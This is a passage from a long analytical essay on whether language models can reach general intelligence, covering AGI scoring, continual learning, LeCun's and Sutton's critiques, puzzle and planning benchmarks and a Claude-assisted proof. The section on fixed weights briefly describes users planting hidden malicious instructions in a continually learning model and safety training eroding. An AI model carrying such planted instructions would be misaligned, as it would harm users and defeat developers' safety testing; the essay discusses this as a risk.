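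The meaning of the total is also unclear, because equal weights are hard to justify. Planning is one part of reasoning and is worth a single point, so a system that couldn't plan at all could score 99%. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the underlying theory of human intelligence lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors left out six physical or sensory ones and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval. Merging those two again would raise GPT-5's score to 61%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory but measures memory and speed separately from its generality score. Leaving those abilities out of the table above would raise GPT-5's score to 77%.

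Fares Fourati objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that a plain average lets strengths make up for a complete failure elsewhere. He uses a family of averages instead:

AGI_p = ((1/n) Σ sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score on each of n abilities. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p penalise weaknesses more. Averaging over p from −1 to 1 gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (He used the paper's first version, where GPT-5's total was 58%.)

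His method is also partly arbitrary. At p = 0, where the formula becomes a geometric mean, a single zero would make the whole score zero, so he replaces zeros with one in a million and gets 16% for GPT-5. Using one in a hundred would have given 39%. In another of his examples, raising only a model's storage score from 0 to 30% adds three points to the plain average but raises the geometric mean from 16% to 55%.

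The choice of weights matters less for people, because someone who does well on one ability tends to do well on the others. Models are much more uneven, so changing the weights can move GPT-5's overall score from 24% to 77%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. Hendrycks and his co-authors seem to share the worry. They write that a system with 90% overall and zero for storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores. GPT-5's zero for storage is better evidence for Patel's view than its overall score of 57%.

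### Whether notes are enough

Many people accept that the weights don't change but don't think this matters much. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues with fair confidence that context and stored notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* calls it plausible that such additions, together with scaling and better training, will be enough.

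This position has become stronger since Patel first described his saxophone students. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that build their own libraries of reusable skills and revise their working rules after feedback. A saved program is much better than a saved tip because the next session can run it without learning anything. Such notes can therefore hold a skill if someone can write it down as a procedure, but they are less likely to capture an editor's sense of which clip is funny.

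The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, shares Amodei's view that models without continual learning could still have "a transformational impact". That is probably true, and it matters for succession by drift, but it matters less for a system that would have to run things without people. Such a system would keep facing situations that nobody had trained it for, and with fixed weights it would depend on somebody else to retrain it.

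If models learned in their weights, copies doing different jobs could combine what they learned, which human workers can't do. Patel pointed out in June 2025 that one model would then in effect be learning every job at once. He thought it might become a superintelligence fairly quickly, even without further advances in methods. Greenblatt replied that this could take longer if learning efficiently from each example requires a lot of computing power. By December, Patel no longer expected the first company with continual learning to pull far ahead of its competitors, because he thought the ability would arrive gradually, starting with weak versions.

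### Fixed weights and safety

Fixed weights also have a safety advantage, because a developer can test a model before release and know that customers will get the same network. Transformer notes that if a model updated itself after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its original training. Hou and colleagues report that training models on one new task after another has reduced their general ability and weakened the effects of their safety training, though some of the measured loss is recoverable.

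Notes weaken this advantage, since they can change what a model does while its weights stay the same. A test before release can't cover notes that don't exist yet. But people can read and delete notes, which they can't do with a lesson stored in the weights. One customer's notes also don't have to affect anyone else.

Patel accepts that continual learning would cause problems. If companies merge lessons from many users into one model, a user could try to plant a hidden malicious instruction in it. He also knows of little research on keeping a model safe while its weights keep changing. He worries that governments will write rules that rely on testing models between training and release, a stage that may soon disappear. He would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections.

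Safety is a good reason to keep weights fixed, but it may not be enough to make companies do so. Anthropic reportedly used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June. Patel argues that a company couldn't wait that long if its competitors' models were learning from customers in the meantime. He also expects customers to be reluctant to leave a model that has spent months learning their business, just as they would be reluctant to replace an experienced employee with a new intern. His inspections would have to work under that commercial pressure, and if they were quarterly, a model that learns from millions of sessions a day could change for about ninety days between checks.

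## The view that language models are the wrong kind of system

Amodei and Patel disagree about what a language model still needs, but both would start from a language model, whereas LeCun would not. In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) predicted that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain and said we should welcome this, but he doesn't think that predicting text will get them there. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, agrees with him about text prediction for different reasons, and the two disagree about what to build instead.

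### Errors that accumulate

LeCun's best-known argument is a version of the one about small errors adding up, which Bachmann and Nagarajan did not consider the main problem. He pictures all possible replies as a tree that branches at every token, with the good replies as a small part of it. Suppose that each token has a chance e of leaving the good part, and that the model can never get back. The chance that a reply of n tokens is still good is then

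P = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, a model gets 99% of its tokens right and would have about a 37% chance of writing a good 100-token paragraph. At 1,000 tokens, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000.

Training can make e smaller. In posts collected in Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun replied that this reduces the problem without removing it. Miranda (2026) calculated in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that P falls to one half after roughly 70 tokens if e is 1%, and after roughly 700 if e is 0.1%. Reducing e tenfold therefore allows only a tenfold increase in length for the same P.

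The algebra is right, but it depends on three assumptions that Miranda lists: the chance of an error is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. LeCun added "assuming independence of errors" to a later version of the slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He also admitted to Lex Fridman that the assumption is a strong one, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recalls in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. In practice, the earlier text makes many tokens almost certain, and a few choices matter much more than the rest. The earlier text doesn't always help the model, though. GPT-4, for example, went on to defend its wrong answer to Bubeck's sum.

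The assumption about recovery matters more. Suppose a reply that has gone wrong has a chance r of getting back on track at each token. In the long run, it will be on track a fraction r/(r + e) of the time, however long it gets. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is about 91%. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits real systems with a checker attached, but he has not reported any results.

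Reasoning models are good evidence against the version of LeCun's argument in which models can't recover from errors. They can write thousands of tokens before they answer. A model would have to make a mistake in no more than about one token in 14,000 to have an even chance of writing 10,000 tokens without any. It seems more likely that these models make mistakes and fix some of them. But a model has to notice a mistake to fix it. That is easy in programming when a test fails, but there is no comparable test for a bad judgement in a business plan. LeCun's argument therefore still partly applies to long tasks without reliable checks.

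He made a related argument about computation in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024). A network takes a fixed number of steps from input to output, he said, whereas reasoning takes more steps on harder problems and searches among several possible answers, as a chess player does. The number of steps is fixed for each token, but a reasoning model can write more tokens when the problem is harder, so the limit doesn't apply to the system as a whole.

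LeCun has more recently objected, according to the Taiwanese report *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步* (鉅亨網), that a model reasoning in writing compares passages by how much they sound like a good plan, and doesn't predict what would happen if someone carried the plan out. The objection seems too strong for maths and code, where developers reward the steps that led to a correct answer, however they sounded. It is more plausible for physical actions, which are much harder to practise millions of times.

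### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun also thinks that text leaves out most of what people know. His 2024 slides compared a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, or about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, with a child of four. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he assumed that the optic nerves have 2 million fibres carrying about 10 bytes a second each:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes

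This is about fifty times the model's data. LeCun later lowered his estimate for the child to about 10¹⁴ bytes, in a debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind reported by The Decoder. In July 2026 he said that a four-year-old has seen "as much training data as the biggest LLMs", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. The fiftyfold difference has disappeared, partly because he changed his estimate and partly because companies now train models on more text.

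LeCun's argument is mostly about the kind of data a child gets, so it doesn't really depend on the child getting more of it. Within months, babies learn that unsupported things fall and that hidden objects still exist, facts that few people write down. LeCun also doubts that text methods can be extended to video. A model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video.

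LeCun explains the gap that Patel found differently. Patel counted words, and concluded that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that models need. If we also count what people see, the amounts are roughly equal. A 17-year-old may be able to learn to drive in 20 hours because she already has a good model of how objects move. If Patel is right, models need a better way of learning from scarce data, whereas if LeCun is right, we need different data and a system that can use it.

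But bytes are a crude measure, because one moment of video is nearly the same as the next. People born blind also learn to reason and plan, although they have touch and hearing. So vision is probably not necessary for the three missing abilities, though some experience of acting in the world may be.

Brown replied in the debate that models can solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and that researchers have found internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. This is good evidence that a model can learn abstract reasoning largely from text, but much weaker evidence that it could learn a physical task such as loading a dishwasher that way.

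### A design built around planning

LeCun described his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), and his Harvard slides go through it in detail. A perception module first estimates the current state of the world, s₀. The system imagines a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and a world model W predicts the state after each one:

sₜ₊₁ = W(sₜ, aₜ)

A cost function C then scores the predicted states. It gives lower costs to states closer to the goal and high costs, which LeCun calls guardrails, to states the designers want to prevent. Before the system acts, an actor module searches for the actions that minimize the total cost ΣC(sₜ). Engineers already use this procedure, called model predictive control. LeCun wants the system to learn W by watching the world, so engineers don't have to write it by hand.

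Planning would be built into such a system. Given Bubeck's sum, it would compare different digits before answering. For long plans, LeCun proposes several levels of world model. In his example of a trip from his office at New York University to Paris, the top-level plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport becomes the goal at the level below, where the plan is to go down to the street and find a taxi.

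He is much less specific about memory. His slides list persistent memory as a requirement, but the memory module in the diagram is short-term and stores states and their costs. The design would therefore address planning much more directly than learning on the job.

The world model doesn't predict every detail. If you push an open bottle of water, you know that it may fall over, but you can't predict which way it will fall or how light will reflect off it. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, converts the present and the future into abstract descriptions and predicts one from the other. During training, the network could learn to give everything the same description, which would make its predictions accurate but useless. Researchers call this collapse, and to prevent it they have to add a term to the training goal that rewards the network for keeping information.

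LeCun says the guardrails would make the system safe by design. He concedes, in the Taiwanese report, that the designers could get the cost function wrong and that the world model could make bad predictions. He thinks people could find and fix such faults more easily than a language model's made-up facts.

### Results so far

The best-known test of this approach on robots is V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, when LeCun was still at Meta (Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the paper's abstract). The researchers trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach it what actions do. They used the network to plan how robot arms in two laboratories would pick up and place objects, given an image of the goal. They had collected no data from those robots and given them no training for the task. This is an impressive demonstration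 of planning with a learned world model, though moving an object to a new place is still much simpler than clearing a dinner table.

The Taiwanese report also describes LeWorldModel, a March 2026 model with only 15 million weights. It succeeded 96% of the time on Push-T, a simple task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, and planned up to nearly 50 times faster than existing methods. The researchers trained it directly on pixels, without the instability that had made earlier JEPA models hard to train. This solves an engineering problem, but on a very small task.

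The main rivals in robotics are vision-language-action models, which extend language models to control a robot. LeCun says they have basically failed. VLATest, a 2025 study, tested seven of them and found that changes in lighting or camera angle could make their success rates fall sharply. Those models all came out before 2025, so newer ones may do better, and the study doesn't show whether a JEPA model would have handled the same changes.

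In November 2025, LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving Meta, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He then co-founded AMI Labs in Paris and raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round. The company wants to sell world models for industrial uses such as running power plants and making medicines. In July 2026 LeCun said that its models could already flag physically impossible events in a video. In a 2026 interview, he promised demonstrations in robotics, industrial control and health care within 12 to 18 months, according to Video Highlight's automatic summary, *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*.

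Outsiders can't yet judge much of this. In September, TechCrunch ran *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which is listed under ClawBeat. AMI is a very young company, so its lack of published results is only weak evidence against its methods. But LeCun now has a financial interest in language models being a dead end, as Amodei does in their success.

### Learning from consequences

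Sutton argues that a system trained to imitate has no goal of its own. It learns what a person would probably write next, but gets no feedback on what happened as a result of the writing. His objection would apply even to a language model trained on every video in the world.

He and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, developed this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents that act over long periods and learn from rewards from the world instead of people's opinions of an answer. Someone who rates a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what already looks good to them, but baking the cake may show that a strange recipe works. An imitator can combine human knowledge in new ways, but it needs feedback from the world to discover where that knowledge is wrong.

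On Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed, his former student, connected this to continual learning. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore always an approximation, which the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton complained that in language models "the weights never change," and he found it bizarre to expect PhD-level expertise from a system that has stopped learning.

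Javed also called synthetic data, which companies generate to supplement human text, "a big mistake". The interviewer pointed out that companies have successfully trained self-driving cars mostly in simulators. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators when they differed from reality. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Somebody would have to work out how to do this before they could generate the right data, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights could discover it.

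This directly challenges Amodei's plan to train models in large numbers of practice environments. But that plan also weakens Sutton's argument, because a model that earns a reward for making a program work learns from consequences during training. His complaint about goals is therefore much stronger against models that have only been pre-trained than against today's models. His complaint about deployed models still holds, since people choose the tasks, write the checks that score them and normally stop the learning before release.

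Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He doesn't object to giving an agent prior knowledge as long as it can keep learning, so in principle he could accept a system that started as a language model.

Sutton and LeCun both want agents to learn a model of the world and use it to plan, but they disagree about reinforcement learning. In his slides, LeCun complains that it takes "insane amounts of trials" and recommends using it only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted result. Sutton considers reward and trial central to intelligence. Their shared doubts about language models are more credible because they come from separate arguments. Still, neither has published a system that reasons or plans as well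 as a language model across a wide range of tasks.

### Proposals and outside checkers

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies planning, makes the narrower claim that language models are good at suggesting plans but bad at telling whether the plans would work. LeCun's slides cite an early study from Kambhampati's group as evidence that models can't plan.

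In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues proposed the LLM-Modulo framework, in which a language model suggests a plan and separate programs check it, for instance by testing whether each action's preconditions hold. If they find a fault, the system adds a description of it to the prompt and the model tries again. The system releases a plan only after it passes every check. Any plan it releases is therefore as reliable as the checkers, however unreliable the model is, but the model may never find a plan that passes.

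Reasoning models complicate this claim. Kambhampati has argued that when developers reward a model for answers that pass a check, they build some of the checker's knowledge into the model. That description is reasonable, but it implies that the model may later produce good plans without a checker.

The framework works best where someone can write down exactly what each action does, as in logistics, but nobody has a program that can check a plan for winning an election. The outside checker only has to be outside the network, so it could be another program in the same system. Even if Kambhampati is entirely right, a machine could therefore plan without human help wherever such programs exist.

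The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for over a decade that models imitate the patterns of language without understanding causes or logic, according to The Decoder. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols. In July 2025 he claimed that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated him, because they did better when they could run code.

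If a language model that runs code counts as the hybrid Marcus wanted, then he and Amodei can both claim its success, and they disagree largely about who deserves the credit. Their disagreement still matters for forecasts, because Marcus expects progress to depend on how well engineers design the symbolic parts, while Amodei expects it to come mostly from scale.

### Dates

LeCun's dates are closer than his tone suggests. In October 2024 he told Shaastra that in six or seven years, by about 2031, researchers would know whether they were on a good path to the intelligence of an animal. He said that, with luck, human-level intelligence could follow "within the decade". Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns* reports a less hopeful estimate from him of at least ten years.

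In April 2026 LeCun said that "at the very best" people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His most hopeful date, again about 2031, is not very different from Karpathy's estimate of about 2035 for AGI, even though Karpathy considers the remaining problems of language models tractable. They disagree mainly about what kind of system will get there.

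LeCun expects language models to lose their central place sooner. At Davos in early 2025, he predicted a new kind of AI within three to five years and said that "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", adding that he meant as the central component of a system, according to AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025). This fits his more recent proposal, in the Taiwanese report, to keep language models as an interface and for work such as code and maths, while a world model does the planning. His prediction could therefore come true even if companies kept using language models.

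The most testable of LeCun's dated predictions, made in 2026, is that by early 2027 the need for a new approach will be obvious to everyone, although nobody will have a solution. OpenAI and Anthropic showed no sign of agreeing in the autumn of 2026. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun called Amodei "deluded" in October.

The other critics are less precise about timing. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029. The summary of the podcast with Sutton and Javed gives Oak Lab's target, a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, but no year. Kambhampati's claim is about what a language model can do by itself, so it doesn't imply a date for a system that also includes checkers.

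### Claims that failed and claims that stand

In January 2022 LeCun told Lex Fridman that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves too. He thought that no text explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Later language models easily answered that the object would move.

In his Harvard slides of March 2024, LeCun said that language models were not good for reasoning, planning, maths or using tools such as search engines and calculators. The claims about maths and tools were clearly wrong. LeCun now accepts this about maths, and said in Seoul in October 2026 that language models do very well at programming and maths, according to IT之家's *AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported that he had already called them superhuman at translation and some coding.

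He now says these tasks involve predictable sequences, unlike most of the real world. This may be right, but in 2024 he listed maths among the things models were bad at, so the explanation came after the result. The explanation would be more convincing if he said in advance which other tasks involve predictable sequences.

His 2024 claim about reasoning has also become hard to defend in its general form, and whether his claim about planning holds depends on which test one accepts. In a newer example, many models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away, although the car has to be there too. This example has the same weakness as the table, because a developer can correct a model's answer to a verbal puzzle, and the correction doesn't show whether the model has learned anything general about the physical world.

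The claims about physical skill have held up much better. LeCun again pointed out in Seoul that there are no fully autonomous cars that can drive everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive with a little practice. Nor is there a household robot that can do a new chore without training. These failures are evidence against the idea that skill with language brings skill with everything else, but only weak evidence for LeCun's own design, because nobody has built such a robot with a world model either.

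## What tests show about reasoning and planning

It is easier to test whether models can reason and plan than whether they can learn a job, because researchers can invent new problems and have a program check every step of an answer.

### Puzzles that get longer

The best-known evidence that reasoning models don't really reason came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) chose four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player has to move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

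To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves M therefore satisfies M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives

M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 31 moves with five discs, 255 with eight, 1,023 with ten and 32,767 with fifteen. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution but doesn't make the next move any harder to work out.

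In the other puzzles, the player had to swap two groups of checkers, take pairs of people across a river in a small boat, or restack blocks. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each size, and a simulator checked every move. Models that answered immediately did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds got almost nothing right. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five discs, and models began to fail at about eight.

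As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although most were far below their length limit. Accuracy collapsed at about the same point even when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it. This suggests that finding a strategy was not the models' only difficulty.

Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus. He estimated that a model needs about 10 tokens to write down a move. Listing the moves for fifteen discs would then take about 330,000 tokens, five times the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for fifteen discs, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. The program is also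 a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model could have recalled it.

The length limit can't explain a failure at eight discs, because that solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that models misjudge how long their output can be. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still struggled at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four discs and often moved them back and forth legally without finishing.

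Lawsen's objection to the river puzzle was stronger. With a three-place boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people, and Apple had counted those cases as failures. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini got 100 pairs across in a four-place boat. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-place boat, where very few sequences of moves work. In Apple's tests, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a solvable version with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves.

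Part of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi occurs because puzzles with more discs take more moves, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. By LeCun's formula, a model that gets 99% of its moves right whatever the number of discs, and never recovers from a mistake, would finish five discs 73% of the time but eight discs only 8% of the time. This doesn't explain the whole collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

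If small errors are the problem, software can catch many of them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a fresh copy of a model, which saw only what it needed for that move. The software asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the chance of choosing the right move is

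P = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the system would choose about one wrong move in a million. Twenty discs take 1,048,575 moves, so its chance of finishing without a mistake would be about one in three. Raising k to 4 would increase that to about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues' system made all the moves without an error, using fairly small models that don't write out their reasoning.

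But people had decided in advance what counted as a step, and voting works only if the right move is the most common answer. Some researchers think the problem remains. *LEAD* (2026), which also breaks the Tower of Hanoi into single moves, treats a failure to recover from mistakes as the bottleneck in long chains of reasoning. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Apple's approach to nine kinds of puzzle and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

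Apple's experiment is good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not carry out long procedures reliably. It is much weaker evidence that they couldn't reason, since many people would also make a mistake if they had to write down all 1,023 moves without touching the discs.

### Research mathematics

In mathematics, the hard part is usually finding the idea. Tier 4 is the hardest section of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult original problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4's 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

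The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, has 43 problems, and the update corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The change in problems probably explains very little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% would have solved only about 9% of the valid ones, far below 97.6%.

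FrontierMath problems have known answers, but nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, this function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had produced a new result about the zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called the result significant progress on a related problem, but stressed that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

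On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that the work took about six weeks. Alpöge published the proof as code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The main risk is that such a proof establishes a slightly different statement from the one people care about.

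The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which work on Lean and its mathematics library, certified the proof the next day. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis, and separate programs checked the proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version, on which many other results depend.

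Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq in the same week, which is a reason to be careful about its employee's description of what Claude did. The listing gives little reason to doubt the proof, because the checks don't depend on trusting Anthropic.

Mathematicians accept the achievement but are uneasy about the form of the proof. Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, called it "an announcement of historic significance". James Maynard, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at Oxford, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. The original proof ran to about 17 million lines, but Zvi Mowshowitz reported on his blog that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000, which should make it easier to study.

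The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The delay is therefore not evidence that the institute has found a fault.

Alpöge says that he directed the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then often "outpaced" him, making technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof was new, so Claude could not have recalled it from its training data. Claiming that models can't reason therefore requires a definition of reasoning that excludes finding new proofs.

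The proof is less useful as evidence about planning, because a person chose the approach. Claude's earlier attempt, in August, had failed. Choosing a direction may therefore have been where Claude most needed help, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic may have improved the model between the two attempts.

### Planning with renamed blocks

Tests of planning usually specify a small world completely. In Blocksworld, a hand can hold one block at a time, and the only actions are picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking. The system gets a starting arrangement and a goal and must write a list of actions, which a program checks. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests from Kambhampati's group, made this a standard way to test language models.

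*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested the suspicion that models were using their general knowledge of blocks instead of working from the rules. It changed the names, so that "pickup" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The rules stayed the same, so a system that worked from them should have done just as well. With one kind of prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems with the ordinary names, one with the misleading names and none when the names were random strings.

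Models did much better by 2024. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the normal problems. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of them, but only 52.8% when the names were misleading and 37.3% when they were random. The problems were small, with three to five blocks and plans of at most 16 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every renamed problem in about a quarter of a second on average.

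Companies have since replaced all these models. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new and much harder problems in eight small worlds, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. They compared language models without tools to three conventional planners, and later added Gemini 3.1 Pro to the comparison. The planners were LAMA, the usual baseline in such studies, and two that won sections of a 2023 planning competition.

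| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its score when the names in the problems were changed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 6%. Recognising familiar puzzles doesn't seem to explain how well Gemini did. It recognised four of the eight disguised worlds from their structure, for example working out that a puzzle about pushing boxes was Sokoban, and could then have used what it had learned about Sokoban in training. But it solved seven fewer problems in those four worlds and seven fewer in the four it didn't recognise.

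Scores varied widely between worlds. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in one world and 44 of 45 in another, both of which involve repetitive patterns of actions. It solved only 16 in a world about planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31, and 15 in Sokoban, where Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out again, so a system has to anticipate that mistake.

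Conventional planners also need far less computing power. In this comparison they used one processor core and up to 30 minutes per problem, and often needed only seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. A company that only wanted to solve problems of this kind would do much better to use a conventional planner. But this difference matters less to the dispute about what language models can do than the fact that they can now solve such problems.

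Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) then studied whether models find the shortest plan in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. They noticed that Blocksworld has the same structure as Bachmann and Nagarajan's map, where several paths lead out from a centre. The table is the centre and each tower is a path. To reach a buried block, the model has to work out which tower contains it from a shuffled list of which block is on which.

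In their main tests, each block that the model needs is in a different tower, so the shortest plan is easy to calculate. The model clears each needed block and then builds the new tower:

C = Σ 2d + 2(g − 1)

Here d is the number of blocks on top of each needed block, and g is the number of needed blocks. One of the simplest problems was to put a block with seven others on top of it onto a block with three on top. With ten blocks to clear and two needed blocks, this takes 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 steps.

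When Gemini 3 Pro succeeded, it used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan. Summaries of its reasoning showed that it traced one tower at a time. It seems to have worked through the problem in writing, which the small networks in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment had no opportunity to do.

Bohnet and colleagues write that models track the shortest possible plan "with near-perfect precision", which seems too generous. On their standard test with many needed blocks, about 58% of Gemini's plans worked, and only 21% of its answers were the shortest possible. When they put two needed blocks in each tower, so Gemini could no longer treat every tower separately, the share of shortest-possible answers fell to 10%, and its working plans were about 25–35% longer than necessary. The LAMA planner did worse than Gemini on the largest problems, but many of those problems split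 into independent parts, which suits a model that handles one part at a time.

Models can therefore find a sequence of actions that works in a fully specified world, even when things in that world have unfamiliar names. This contradicts the general claim that language models can't plan. Kambhampati's advice to check their plans is still sound, because the best model in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and a user without a checker may not know which ones.

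### The length of task that models can complete

Few jobs look like Blocksworld, so researchers also measure how long a real task can be before models fail. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, calls this length a time horizon. Skilled people first do a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

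P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The constant b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It is measured by how long a task takes a human, and a model may take much less time to do the same task.

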